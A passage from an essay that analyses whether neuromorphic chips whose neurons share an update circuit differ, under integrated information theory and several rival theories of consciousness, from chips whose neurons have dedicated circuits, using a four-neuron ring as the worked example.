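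| Connection | The circuit through which the spike passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D to A | Belongs to the receiver | Kept |
| A to B | Belongs to the sender | Kept |
| B to C | Belongs to a third unit | Noise |
| C to D | Belongs to a third unit | Noise |

The ring has become a chain from D to A to B, with C cut off, and its φs is zero. Giving the circuit to another neuron only breaks the ring in a different place. Leaving the circuit in the background preserves even less of the ring, since the rules assign a background element that carries signals between units to at most one unit. Splitting the circuit does not help either, because every spike must pass through the same adder and comparator.

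The published rules require a macro unit to keep the same parts throughout its update, and the comparison between the two rings depends largely on this requirement. A defender of virtual neurons could object that the shared circuit is never in two units at the same moment, since it works for A in the first micro step and for B in the second. If ownership could change between micro steps, each piece of causal work would count only once, and all four connections would survive.

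#### Whether each unit holds together

A macro unit must also be irreducible by itself, so its own φs has to be above zero. Tononi and colleagues require this of every unit in a conscious system.

If the circuit belongs to A, the units for B, C and D consist only of memory cells that do not affect one another. B's spike bit in one buffer has no influence on its spike bit in the other, because B's next spike depends on A. The φs of each of these units is zero, as it is for the unconnected pair of units in the published example. A's unit also has a φs of zero, because halving lets influence run in only one direction.

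However, this failure does not distinguish the two rings, because a dedicated neuron made of several gates must pass the same test, and halving causes the same problem there.

#### When the tick begins

The tick also has to start in the right place, because a macro unit's latest four micro steps can end anywhere in the tick. If they end just after the circuit has served B, the newest spikes of A and B come from the current tick, and those of C and D come from the previous one.

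The circuit serves C next and reads B's spike from the previous tick. The description no longer includes that spike, because B's newer one has replaced it, so none of the four firing states determines what C does. C can still influence D, and A can still influence B, but no influence returns to C, so φs is zero. Even if the circuit could belong to all four neurons, the macro ring would exist only when the four micro steps line up with the tick, which happens once every four micro steps. The dedicated ring does not have this problem, since all its neurons update together.

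### More cores, fewer neurons on each

On a real chip, many cores work at once, and a designer can give each one fewer neurons. Suppose the ring runs on two cores that can read each other's spikes directly. If one core serves A and B and the other serves C and D, the first circuit can belong to A and the second to C. Every spike then passes through a circuit belonging to its sender or receiver, and all four connections survive. If one core instead serves A and C and the other serves B and D, each circuit carries two spikes that have no neuron in common, and only one of the two gets through. With the same number of circuits, whether the network keeps all four connections therefore depends on which neurons share a core.

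The layout that passes still has two units, B and D, that are only memory. If units must be irreducible, only a neuron that includes an update circuit could qualify, so a chip cannot have more such units than it has update circuits. On TrueNorth, at most 4,096 of about a million neurons could qualify. In the spoken-digit design by Windhager and colleagues, at most 64 of the 256 neurons in each hidden layer could. Giving each neuron its own circuit removes this limit, but then the circuits are no longer shared.

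This ceiling is an upper limit on how many neurons could take part, not an estimate of φs. Nobody has checked whether a neuron that owns a circuit would pass the other tests when the circuit is used for neighbouring neurons during most of the tick.

The hardware that ends a tick could matter too. On Loihi, the neurons' activity affects how long a tick lasts, because the barrier waits for every core. At a fine enough time step, the cores and the barrier influence each other. The argument that nothing feeds back to the counter therefore does not show that a whole Loihi chip has a φs of zero. But the barrier messages signal only that a core has finished, and bottlenecks like this keep φs low.

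*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes IIT's objection as one about physical organisation, and notes that someone can reject computational functionalism and still accept that digital hardware might be conscious if its architecture meets certain conditions. Marshall and colleagues likewise restrict their conclusion to conventional computers, and write that neuromorphic architectures lack bottlenecks and are more favourable to integrated information. This is not true of every neuromorphic chip, because a TrueNorth core passes 256 neurons through one circuit.

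Their statement is also a reason for further work, not a result. They propose to model a neuromorphic computer simulating a small target and find out whether the computer forms one large complex or many small ones. They think the computer could have almost no cause-effect structure, a rich one unrelated to the simulation, or a rich one that matches the target. They suggest BrainScaleS for such simulations, but each neuron on that platform has its own analog circuit, so the result would leave the question open for virtual neurons.

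## What integrated information theory says of neurons with their own circuits

IIT's proponents have treated neuromorphic hardware as a possible exception to their conclusion about computers since at least 2014. Dedicated neurons remove the shared update circuit that broke up the four-neuron ring, but to be an exception, a chip must also have loops in its wiring, and its spikes must not all pass through one element. Under the revision by Mayner and colleagues, its next state must also not be certain.

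### What the theory's proponents expect

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch attributed the fragmentation of computers to the few inputs and outputs of a logic gate. They add in an endnote that a neuromorphic model of the human brain might one day approach our level of consciousness, if it is built in hardware and does not rely on software. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, from 2019 or later, Koch says that neuromorphic or quantum computers could in principle have much more integrated information than standard chips. The abstract of his talk *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* makes the stronger claim that human-level consciousness "requires neuromorphic computer architectures".

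None of these remarks distinguishes virtual neurons from dedicated ones. The condition in the endnote would exclude SpiNNaker, which updates its neurons in software, but not TrueNorth or Loihi, which have the neuron's rule built into a shared circuit. Under the stricter condition in *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain.

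The argument from few inputs is also weaker than it looks. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) studies a ring in which each unit takes input from itself and its next two neighbours, and turns on if an odd number of the three are on. Mayeux proved that if the ring has at least eight units, and their number is not a multiple of three, the whole ring is a complex in the 2023 version of IIT. Its φs is at least 4 in every state, and every smaller set of its units has a φs below 4. A proof-checking program verified the proof. With 20 units, all of them on, the ring's Φ exceeds 26 million ibits, compared with 391 for the four-unit target in the computer experiment, according to Chandaria and colleagues.

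A large complex therefore doesn't need units with many inputs. Mayeux's ring has no hub, and he ruled out designs with hubs while looking for networks that combine a winning φs with a large Φ. The proof does not directly apply to spiking chips, because a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron would have to fire for one active input, stay silent for two and fire again for three. The ring is also deterministic, so its φs would be zero under the revision.

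### A proposal to model a neuromorphic computer

Marshall and colleagues propose repeating the computer experiment on a neuromorphic computer, such as the BrainScaleS machines in Heidelberg, which researchers can use through the European platform EBRAINS.

Under IIT, a machine with almost no cause-effect structure would be in the same class as ordinary computers. A machine with a rich structure unrelated to that of the system it simulates would have experiences, but not that system's. Simulating a conscious system on this hardware would reproduce its experience only if the machine had a rich structure that matched the system's.

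The calculation will be harder than the one for the 117-unit computer, whose bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. Without bottlenecks, Marshall and colleagues expect to face the full search. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 150 cuts for a system of only four units, and Mayeux puts the limit of exact evaluation at roughly a dozen units. Marshall and colleagues plan to check only the most promising states and cuts, or to sample them at random and attach a confidence interval to φs. They would measure the error on small networks and extrapolate to larger ones. Extrapolating is risky because, as Mayeux warns, architectures that behave very differently at large sizes can look almost the same at sizes small enough to evaluate.

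The plan comes from an essay that shared a prize in November 2025. Brock University's January 2026 news release, *Brock-led team explores framework for researching machine consciousness*, still describes the plan as a possible approach and reports no results. Nobody appears to have published a φs value for any neuromorphic chip since.

### One router for many neurons

The claim that neuromorphic architectures lack bottlenecks is false for time-multiplexed cores and only partly true for chips with dedicated neurons. DYNAP-SE has dedicated neurons, but every spike still passes through the core's address encoder, its router and, at the receiving end, a broadcast bus.

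These parts hardly delay the spikes, but IIT's rules for macro units concern which unit each part belongs to, not its speed. Suppose the four-neuron ring runs on one DYNAP-SE core, each neuron is a macro unit, and the time step is long enough for a spike to arrive and take effect. The router can belong to at most one neuron, so two of the four connections become noise and φs is zero, as it is with a shared update circuit. This is inferred from the published rules, and IIT's proponents might not accept it, since the router only passes spikes on and stores no neuron's potential.

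At a finer grain, neurons can affect a router, unlike the counter in a time-multiplexed core. The router responds to the neurons that fire and affects those that receive the spikes, so a set that contains both could have a φs above zero, though probably a low one. A cut that removes the neurons' influence on the router changes only the few bits that hold the current address, yet thousands of connections could cross that cut. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives five example networks of six units. One has a single unit as a bottleneck, and another has a Φ of 6,747 ibits, far more than the complexes in the rest.

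Spikey is closer to what Marshall and colleagues describe. Each input row carries spikes from one neuron, and every connection has its own synapse circuit, so the row can belong to the sender and the synapse to the receiver. All four connections of the ring remain. BrainScaleS-2 is an intermediate case because up to 64 neurons can share an input line and a circuit that sends out their spikes. The chip has 512 neurons and needs at least eight of these output circuits, so an experimenter could probably give each neuron of a four-unit target its own route. A network that used the whole chip would have to share routes, so a positive result for a small target would not show that a full chip forms one complex.

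Adjustable resistors on DYNAP-SE2 link neighbouring neurons in a grid without using the spike network, and current flows through them in both directions. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, single out densely connected, grid-like systems as candidates for a high Φ and argue that random wiring cannot reach the highest values. The resistors form a grid, but it is far from dense because they connect only neighbours.

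### Loops that depend on the program

Many of the networks that engineers run on neuromorphic chips, such as the digit classifiers in the FPGA experiments by Abderrahmane and colleagues, have no feedback, so their φs is zero. It remains zero even if every neuron has its own circuit. At most, each neuron could form a tiny complex alone, since its membrane's state depends partly on its earlier state.

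On a chip with dedicated neurons and a synapse array, the weights determine whether a loop exists. If the weight from D to A is zero, forcing D to fire changes nothing in A, even though the synapse circuit between them is intact. Under IIT, the same chip can therefore contain a four-neuron complex with one set of weights and none with another, whereas a stored-program computer stays fragmented whatever program it runs.

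A silent ring has the same φs as one with spikes travelling around it. Marshall and colleagues distinguish inactive neurons, which still contribute to integrated information, from neurons that cannot fire, which do not. Disabling one neuron in the ring breaks the loop.

### Randomness from heat

Under the revision, φs can't exceed the differentiation, which measures how unpredictable the system's next state is. The six-unit directed cycle in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* has a φs of 1.74 in the 2023 version. The formula for the noisy ring gives nearly the same value, 1.72, for six neurons that each copy their predecessor correctly 98% of the time. The revision would lower their φs to about 0.17, because their next state is so predictable.

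Mayner and colleagues analysed a different six-unit network, in which a parameter K sets how reliably the units respond to their inputs. When K is below about 0.8, the network is so noisy that it splits into complexes of two units. When K is above about 2.8, it is so predictable that differentiation starts to limit φs. Its φs is highest at an intermediate K.

Analog circuits have a source of randomness that digital circuits suppress. Heat makes electrons move randomly, so the voltage on a capacitor fluctuates by about √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and C the capacitance. For the 7.72-picofarad capacitor in a DYNAP-SE2 neuron, this is about 23 microvolts at room temperature. A logic gate has a much smaller capacitance, so its voltage may fluctuate by a couple of millivolts. But its two output levels are several hundred millivolts apart, and the next gate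 restores the signal to one of them, so the noise almost never changes a bit. An analog neuron has no such restoring step, so noise changes the time at which its voltage crosses the threshold.

Thermal noise of 23 microvolts causes frequent errors only if the neuron's voltage ends up close to its threshold. The noisy ring's revised φs is highest when each neuron's error rate is about 14%. To reach that rate, the voltage would have to end up within about 25 microvolts of the threshold, an amount that a typical leak removes in 14 microseconds. If each spike took its target 100 microvolts past the threshold, the ring's φs would be below 0.0001. Smaller capacitors elsewhere in the circuit are noisier, with about 200 microvolts at a tenth of a picofarad, but a designer who wants reliable spikes will choose larger margins. These are estimates from a textbook formula, not measurements, and they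 suggest that an analog ring with strong connections is almost as predictable as a digital one.

Large recurrent networks have a better chance. A neuron that receives many excitatory and inhibitory spikes can stay near its threshold, where a tiny fluctuation determines whether or when it fires. If the network is sensitive to spike times, these shifts can add up over a longer time step. Mayner and colleagues draw a similar connection to the brain, which on some accounts operates near the boundary between order and disorder.

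Manufacturing differences between transistors do not count as randomness here, because they are fixed and the same state still leads to the same next state.

IIT calculates what a system would do if someone set it to other states. According to *Life as Plasmas* (2026), a paper that ties consciousness to physical self-maintenance, noise in a physical substrate actually pushes the system towards such states, while nothing in digital hardware does. IIT doesn't require such a push, because its calculation uses what would happen after an intervention, whether or not one ever takes place.

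### Continuous circuits in a discrete theory

φs is defined for units with two states that change in steps. An analog neuron has neither. Marshall and colleagues expect to derive the transition probabilities of an artificial system from its architecture and update rules, but the membranes on BrainScaleS have no update rule. Someone would have to choose a time step, decide which voltages count as which state, and measure or model the noise.

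A single noisy unit shows how much the time step matters. Suppose it switches at random between two states, on average every 100 milliseconds. The longer the step, the less likely the unit is to finish the step in the state where it began.

| Time step | Probability of ending in the same state | φs in the 2023 version | φs under the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.990 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 10 ms | 0.909 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
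| 36 ms | 0.743 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100 ms | 0.568 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the 2023 version, φs keeps rising towards 1 as the time step gets shorter, so a truly continuous unit has no best step. Under the revision, φs peaks at a step of about 36 milliseconds, and the unit's randomness sets this time scale. This may make the revision better suited to analog hardware, but the calculation covers only a single unit. The theory also builds longer steps from a shortest one, which a continuous circuit may not have.

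With several units, a very short step can also make neurons look unconnected, because A's spike cannot bring B to its threshold within, say, one microsecond. This can be avoided only if the circuits between the neurons also count as units. A long step conflicts with the requirement that each unit's next state depend on the current states and not on the other units' next states. On DYNAP-SE2's resistor grid, A's and B's voltages affect each other throughout any step, so their next states are linked. The requirement therefore holds only approximately, and the approximation is better for short steps.

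Real-valued states are less of an obstacle than continuous time. He and colleagues apply the analysis they developed for φ and other properties of small networks to trained recurrent networks with real-valued states, but these networks usually still advance in discrete time steps.

It is also unclear what the units of an analog chip would be. Tononi and Koch suggest starting with physical components such as transistors and looking for the scale with the highest value. For the human brain, they expect that scale to be neurons over about 100 milliseconds. A digital transistor is either on or off, but a subthreshold transistor carries a current that varies smoothly, with no value that divides "on" from "off". Neurons fit the two-state rule better because they either fire or stay silent. An analog neuron also looks more like a whole than the digital neurons in the ring do, because its potential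 determines when it fires and firing resets its potential. Its synapse circuits affect the membrane but are not affected by it, so they would probably count as background belonging to the receiving neuron. Nobody has tested an analog neuron against the rules for macro units.

### Digital chips with dedicated neurons

The dedicated digital ring has no shared circuit and no noise, so it separates the effect of sharing from that of determinism. If its stored bits are the units and one tick is the time step, each neuron's spike bit depends only on its predecessor's. The four spike bits therefore form a loop with a φs of 2 in the 2023 version, without any macro units. The table compares this ring with the alternatives, treating the noisy ones as rings in which each neuron errs 1% of the time. All values are inferred from the published definitions.

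| Four-neuron ring | φs in the 2023 version | φs under the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Shared update circuit, no errors | 0 | 0 |
| Shared update circuit, 1% errors | 0 | 0 |
| Own circuits and direct wires, no errors | 2 | 0 |
| Own circuits and direct wires, 1% errors | 1.89 | 0.06 |
| Own circuits and one shared router, 1% errors | 0 | 0 |

Under both versions of the theory, neurons that share an update circuit have zero integrated information, and noise does not change this because it does not add the missing connections. Determinism matters only under the revision, which assigns zero to every error-free ring, whether its neurons are virtual or dedicated. The 2023 version therefore distinguishes an error-free digital chip with dedicated neurons from one with virtual neurons, while the revision does not, at least at this grain.

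Random numbers do not necessarily change this. Many digital chips produce them with a deterministic procedure, which gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same state. The next state is therefore certain whether the generator is part of the system or in the background, where the calculation holds it in its current state. A physical noise source could make a difference.

The conclusion about digital chips is less secure at a coarser grain. For example, a digital neuron might fire after every second incoming spike. Described only as firing or silent, it responds to a spike about half the time, because the description leaves out whether it has already counted one. A network of such neurons could have many possible next states. But each neuron must first qualify as a macro unit, and under the revision, perfectly deterministic gates give every group of parts a φs of zero, so none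 could qualify. Real gates do make errors, though extremely rarely. A neuron's φs would then be tiny but not zero, and the rules require only that it be above zero and higher than that of its parts. Whether IIT attributes integrated information to a digital chip with dedicated neurons may therefore depend on rare errors that the chip's designers ignore.

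## Other theories that make physical causes matter

Hardware could also matter to consciousness on theories other than IIT. Some of these began as accounts of processing in the brain but have versions about physical parts, and others set conditions on how a system's states change over time. Their proponents have mostly written about brains and ordinary computers. Only one of the theories below addresses time-multiplexing, so most of the conclusions here about the shared and dedicated rings are inferences.

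### Feedback in the algorithm or in the hardware

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory starts from vision. When an image reaches the eye, a wave of activity sweeps from lower visual areas of the brain to higher ones. This wave is enough for the brain to categorise simple features, but on Lamme's account the person sees the image consciously only when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. His evidence includes masking experiments, in which a second image follows the first so closely that people do not see the first.

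A system has algorithmic recurrence if it repeatedly applies the same operations to its own results, and implementational recurrence if its physical neurons receive signals that depend on their own earlier output. A system can have the first without the second, because a network without loops can copy any finite run of a network with loops. To copy four ticks of the four-neuron ring, an engineer could build a new layer of four neurons for every tick. The spikes would match, but no neuron would ever influence itself. Lamme has suggested that his theory could require only algorithmic recurrence.

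In that form, the theory cannot distinguish the two rings, because D's spikes feed back to A in both. This feedback alone would not make either ring conscious, because the feedback Lamme has in mind organises a scene into objects and background, and the rings have no scene to organise.

The physical form is harder to apply to the shared ring. B's state is stored in the same place in memory on every tick, and what the circuit writes there depends on whether B fired four ticks earlier, so B's stored state depends on its own past output. But the same circuit also processes every other neuron. The circuit and the memory form a physical loop, which would run even if the simulated network had no feedback, because the circuit would still read, change and write back each neuron's number. If the theory requires each neuron to have its own hardware, the shared ring fails and the dedicated ring passes.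 This is an inference, not Lamme's own verdict. Some of his arguments also point to particular neurotransmitters and receptors, and if those are essential, both rings fail.

### Influence in both directions at once

Chandaria and colleagues set a stricter condition, that physical components influence each other simultaneously. Feedback that arrives in sequence does not meet it. They treat the condition as an indicator that should raise confidence in a system's consciousness, not as a strict requirement.

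When two neurons, X and Y, excite each other, dedicated digital circuits update both at the same moment, each in response to the other's last spike. A shared circuit updates X from Y's old spike and then Y from X's old spike. The second spike buffer makes the result the same as a simultaneous exchange, but the exchange takes two turns. Read literally, the condition rules out the shared version. The resistor grid on DYNAP-SE2 meets the condition best, because current flows continuously in both directions between neighbouring neurons.

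The brain would also have trouble meeting a literal reading of "simultaneous", because signals between distant areas take milliseconds each way. The word therefore has to mean that the influences overlap within some period. If that period is a millisecond or longer, all 256 turns on a TrueNorth core fit inside it.

Chandaria and colleagues also give a physical version of global workspace theory. On this theory, many specialised processes compete for a workspace of limited capacity, and a content becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to all of them. In the physical version, groups of neurons compete by inhibiting one another, without a selection algorithm to pick the winner. On a chip with dedicated analog neurons, one group's spikes draw charge off the other group's membranes. TrueNorth has no separate selection algorithm either, but it implements inhibition as addition with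 a negative weight, and a single circuit does all the additions within a core. The competing groups are entries in a memory, which suggests that no two physical components compete.

The shared bus on DYNAP-SE slightly resembles a workspace, since it has limited capacity and broadcasts each spike to 256 neurons. Unlike a workspace, it doesn't select some contents over others, because the arbiter decides only the order of the spikes and the bus eventually carries them all.

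Chandaria and colleagues think neuromorphic chips are more likely than GPUs to meet the physical conditions, partly on the assumption that spiking neurons run in continuous time without a central clock, which is true of only some neuromorphic chips.

| Chip | What paces the neurons | Does a neuron's state evolve between updates? |
|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | A global clock, normally once a millisecond | No |
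| Loihi | Barrier messages that keep all cores on the same tick | No |
| SpiNNaker | Software on ordinary processors | No |
| μBrain | Arriving spikes, with no global clock | No |
| BrainScaleS-2, spiking mode | Each neuron's own currents, though spikes leave in steps of eight nanoseconds | Yes |
| DYNAP-SE | Each neuron's own currents | Yes |

They object to GPUs because a control system activates the transistors in sequence and moves data between memory and processing units on a fixed schedule. A TrueNorth core also fetches its neurons' states in a fixed order, and keeping the memory beside the circuit only shortens the distance the data travels. By their reasoning, the same objection applies to a time-multiplexed core.

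They also allow a coarser test that treats functional modules as the parts. A system would do well on it if many modules read and wrote a common state, a disturbance in one module spread widely, and cutting key links made the whole system lose coherence. The cores of a TrueNorth chip work in parallel, so with a suitable network they might count as modules even though each core updates its neurons one at a time.

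### Ingredients that have to coincide

Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, asks whether a system can have a unified experience if it produces the ingredients one after another. He treats a moment of experience as a set of ingredients, each of which some physical state makes true, and compares two postulates about a short window of time:

- *Chord*: the window contains at least one instant at which all the ingredients hold together, like the notes of a chord.
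- *Arpeggio*: each ingredient has to hold at some instant in the window, but the instants can differ, as in a melody.

If all the ingredients hold at the same instant, each of them holds at some instant, but the reverse does not follow. Bennett defines a machine's concurrency capacity as the largest number of contributors that can be active at one time step. If an experience needs n contributors active together and the capacity is below n, no time window, however long, contains an instant when all n are active. He concludes that under Chord, software on a strictly sequential machine cannot have any experience that needs two or more simultaneous contributors.

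He applies the theorem to single-threaded processors, but it extends easily to neuron circuits. If a contributor is a neuron that the hardware is currently updating, the shared ring has a capacity of one. It updates all four neurons in any four consecutive micro steps, but never two in the same step. The dedicated ring has a capacity of four. A TrueNorth chip could reach 4,096, one for each core.

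The result changes if the ingredients are stored states. Suppose A and C have just fired. On the next tick, the shared circuit records B's spike at micro step 2 and D's at micro step 4. Both bits then stay in memory together throughout the following tick, while the circuit reads them. So "B has fired and D has fired" is true at one instant on both rings, but "the hardware is updating B and D" is true at one instant only on the dedicated one. Chord therefore separates the rings only if an experience depends on neurons being updated at the same time, and not just on their states being stored at the same time. Bennett seems to intend this, since he describes conscious systems as ones whose ingredients act on one another simultaneously. He also concedes that no real machine is perfectly sequential, so someone has to decide which physical scale of concurrency counts.

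Bennett's evidence for Chord comes from the brain. In one masking experiment, synchronised fast rhythms across distant cortical areas accompanied conscious perception, and in deep sleep the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse stays local. Bennett does not claim that this proves Chord, and it is even weaker evidence about shared circuits. The fast rhythms have cycles of very roughly 12 to 30 milliseconds, while a TrueNorth core serves all its neurons within one millisecond. If consciousness needed synchrony only on the scale of those rhythms, time-multiplexed circuits could meet that requirement.

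Bennett, in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, adds that the ingredients may have to influence one another within a limited time, which would cap the size of a conscious system. This condition does not distinguish the two rings, because in both a spike takes four ticks to return to the neuron that started it.

### Whether the hardware's causes follow the computation's

The philosopher Wanja Wiese compares the flow of causes in a machine with the flow in the process it computes. According to a summary by his university, Ruhr University Bochum (2024), a conventional computer separates memory from processing and the brain does not. The brain's areas therefore have a different causal connectivity, which Wiese thinks could be relevant to consciousness.

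Wiese works within the free energy principle, a mathematical framework for systems that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. Such a system can be described physically, by how its states change over time, or computationally, by treating its internal states as encoding probabilities about the outside world, which the system updates by approximate Bayesian inference. The physical description determines the computational one, but many different physical processes can share the same computational description. A computer could therefore carry out a conscious organism's inferences by very different physical means. Wiese and Friston (2021) had already distinguished systems that merely simulate conscious beings from systems that are conscious. Wiese suggests that causal flow may mark the difference.

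In the four-neuron rule, A influences B, B influences C, C influences D, and D influences A. The wires of the dedicated ring follow the same route. On the shared ring, every influence goes from memory into the update circuit and out again, so the hardware's causal connections form a hub with four spokes. By this standard, only the dedicated ring matches its computation. Wiese's verdict is about conventional computers, so applying it to neuron cores is an inference.

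DYNAP-SE lies somewhere in between, because its neurons have their own circuits but share an encoder and router. The brain also has intermediate parts, the axons that carry spikes to their targets, but each axon belongs to only one neuron.

The answer could also depend on the level of description. In the free-energy account of the brain, the behaviour of large populations matters more than that of single neurons, whose random fluctuations average out. If the relevant computation takes place between populations, a designer could put each population on its own core. The connections between cores would then match those between populations, even if the neurons within each core shared a circuit by taking turns.

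Wiese derives the condition from living organisms and offers it only as a candidate requirement for artificial systems. The framework usually starts from an equation for random fluctuations in continuous time. An analog membrane with thermal noise fits that equation directly, but the stored numbers on a digital chip do not. A strict application of the framework would therefore separate analog from digital neurons as well as dedicated from virtual ones.

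### Experience as a path through states

Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman identify experience with a system's path through the space of its possible states, not with its state at an instant. On their view, a richer set of possible paths allows richer experience. In a later version, *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019) define the amount and structure of experience by the topology and geometry of a system's collective dynamics.

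Serial updating changes the path. Suppose again that A and C have just fired. The dedicated ring goes from 1010 to 0101 in a single step. On the shared ring, the buffer for new spikes holds 0000, 0100, 0100 and 0101 after the four micro steps, so it passes through the pattern in which B fires alone. If the circuit served the neurons in reverse order, the buffer would instead pass through 0001, the pattern in which D fires alone. The intermediate pattern therefore depends on the order the chip's designer chose, which never affects the spikes at the end of the tick.

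The difference is larger when the ring is silent. The dedicated neurons stay at one point in their state space. On the shared ring, the counter keeps cycling, so the path through state space is a closed loop even though no neuron fires. Whether that loop matters depends on whether the counter is part of the system.

Moyal and colleagues group fine states into coarser ones, using what they call an optimal partitioning of the state space, and match the coarser states to distinct perceptions. If the partitioning merged all the micro steps of a tick, the detours and the counter would disappear and the two rings would have the same path. We would have to calculate which grouping is optimal for a real core.

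Some stricter work in this tradition finds only a partial correspondence between a digital computer and the network of neurons it simulates, and concludes that if machines can have experience at all, they must be open analog systems that run in continuous time. That excludes the two digital rings and μBrain, even though μBrain's neurons have their own circuits. Dedicated analog neurons remain candidates. IFAT is presumably excluded, because its neurons are analog but their potentials change mainly when the shared circuit reaches them.

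### Chips that must follow their specification

In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) also argue against consciousness on digital processors, without choosing a theory of consciousness. They prove a no-go theorem, which shows that systems running on these processors cannot be conscious if certain assumptions hold. The main assumption is *dynamical relevance*, which means that a conscious system changes over time differently than a theory that leaves out consciousness would predict.

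They illustrate the idea with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, the circuit that models the leak in a textbook neuron. Temperature is dynamically relevant to the voltage because it changes the resistance and so the speed of the discharge, but the colour of the resistor's coating is not.

The other ingredient is verification. Before manufacture, engineers use simulations and formal checks to confirm that a design will carry out the specified computation. Afterwards they test the finished chips. They exclude or suppress any effect that would make the chip depart from its specification, such as electrons that tunnel through a transistor's insulating layer. The proof then runs as follows:

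1. Suppose that a chip is conscious, and that its consciousness alters some physical process in it, possibly at a level far below the bits.
2. Because engineers have verified the chip, its bits still follow the specification.
3. The chip therefore goes through the same computation as it would if its physics followed the theory that leaves consciousness out.
4. Whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation and on levels above that. The chip must therefore be conscious in the second case too.
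5. In the second case, consciousness alters nothing, which contradicts dynamical relevance. The chip is therefore not conscious.

Kleiner and Ludwig apply this to CPUs, GPUs and any other processor that engineers have designed and verified. SpiNNaker clearly qualifies because it uses ordinary ARM processors. TrueNorth, Loihi and μBrain qualify by inference. Loihi's spikes matched those of a software model over a long run, which suggests that such chips keep closely to their specification. Verification applies equally to virtual and dedicated neurons, so the theorem gives the same result for both digital rings.

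A supporter of a causal-structure theory has reason to reject the fourth step, because the theory allows two machines to perform the same computation but differ in consciousness. Kleiner and Ludwig nevertheless read IIT's metaphysics as implying dynamical relevance. They acknowledge that IIT's mathematics does not imply it, since the calculation takes a system's physical behaviour as given and does not change it.

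Dynamical relevance is a strong assumption, and Kleiner and Ludwig do not claim to establish it. They support it by arguing that experiments on consciousness rely on reports and brain signals, and that researchers could learn nothing about consciousness this way if it made no difference to those reports and signals. But they also prove that if consciousness is relevant at a higher level of description, it is relevant at every level below. If quantum theory is taken as the lowest level, as they propose for practical purposes, a conscious brain would have to evolve differently from what quantum theory alone predicts. Many physicalists would rather say that consciousness makes a difference because it consists of ordinary physical processes, which would require no such departure.

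#### What follows for analog circuits

The theorem does not cover analog neurons, because no test confirms that their voltages follow an exact course. Nothing in their circuits corrects for noise or for differences between transistors. Engineers can, however, verify the digital routing on such chips. The theorem therefore leaves the question open for analog neurons, whether they have their own circuits or share one as on IFAT, but it gives no reason to think that any analog chip is conscious.

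Two of Kleiner and Ludwig's replies to objections leave less room for consciousness to affect an analog chip. The first concerns the occasional errors that processors make because verification is imperfect. Kleiner and Ludwig expect consciousness to have systematic effects and most errors to be random. Thermal noise in an analog neuron is random too. The second reply concerns chips that engineers verify against a probabilistic specification. Consciousness could then influence which of the permitted outcomes occurs, but not their probabilities, and Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that this is enough. The same doubt would largely apply to an analog chip if engineers measured the spread of a neuron's spike times and rejected every chip that fell outside it.

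Kleiner and Ludwig's argument rules out consciousness in a chip whose design forces the hardware to conform to a formal system in which consciousness has no part. Unlike the revised version of IIT, it does not rule out a chip for being deterministic. Kleiner and Ludwig say their result is compatible with conscious deterministic systems.

### Integration in recorded activity

Some measures of integration need only a recording of a system's activity. The neuroscientists Adam Barrett and Anil Seth developed such measures for signals like brain recordings, because nobody can set a whole brain to each of its possible states. Supporters of what some researchers call weak IIT look for links between such measures and features of consciousness, without claiming that consciousness is identical to a cause-effect structure. Chandaria and colleagues place mutual information between subsystems at the computational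 level. In their scheme, integration at the causal level requires physical components to constrain one another.

A simple measure in this family takes the information that the whole system's present state carries about its next state and subtracts the information that each part carries about its own next state. If a recording of the ring has one spike going round, the ring visits four states equally often and each determines the next, so the whole carries 2 bits. Each neuron fires on a quarter of the ticks and never twice in a row, so its present state carries only about 0.12 bits about its next state, or 0.49 bits in total for the four neurons. The difference is about 1.5 bits.

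The recorded spikes are the same for both rings, so each ring scores 1.5 bits. No measure that takes only these spikes as input can tell the rings apart. A silent ring scores zero on either chip, because a recording in which nothing changes carries no information. The 2023 version of IIT, by contrast, gives the silent dedicated ring a φs of 2.

On an analog chip, the spikes and therefore the score would vary slightly from run to run, but that variation would reflect noise, not whether the neurons share a circuit. To detect sharing, an experimenter would have to record other things, such as the registers and the counter at every micro step. The counter alone would then add information, because its present value always determines its next one.

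## Arguments that sharing a circuit makes no difference

The two versions of the four-neuron ring produce the same spikes and store the same numbers at the end of every tick. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that systems so alike must also be alike in experience, or that nobody could have evidence of a difference. Most of them wrote about brains and ordinary computers, so applying their arguments to neuron circuits is mostly an inference. The philosopher David Chalmers comes closest to describing time-multiplexing, in a thought experiment where one worker gradually takes over the jobs of many neurons.

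### The same organisation on different hardware

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he wrote in 1993, argued as follows:

1. If two systems have the same fine-grained pattern of causal interaction among their parts, they have the same experiences.
2. A computation, described in enough detail, specifies such a pattern.
3. Any physical system that carries out the right computation therefore has the experiences that go with it.

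Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of interaction among a system's parts. These changes include moving or stretching the system, replacing a small part with another that does the same job, and replacing one kind of link with another, such as a mechanical link with an electrical one. In his view, experience is an organisational invariant, whereas flying is not, because an aeroplane on the ground can keep all its internal workings.

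Whether the two rings share a pattern depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Chalmers describes a computation as a list of components, each with a few possible values, and a rule that gives each component's next value from the current values of all of them. A physical system implements the computation if it has a part for each component, the states of each part correspond to that component's values, and each combination of states, including those that never occur, would reliably cause the right next combination. Chalmers adds that it is natural to also require each component to correspond to a distinct physical region, although he leaves room for alternatives.

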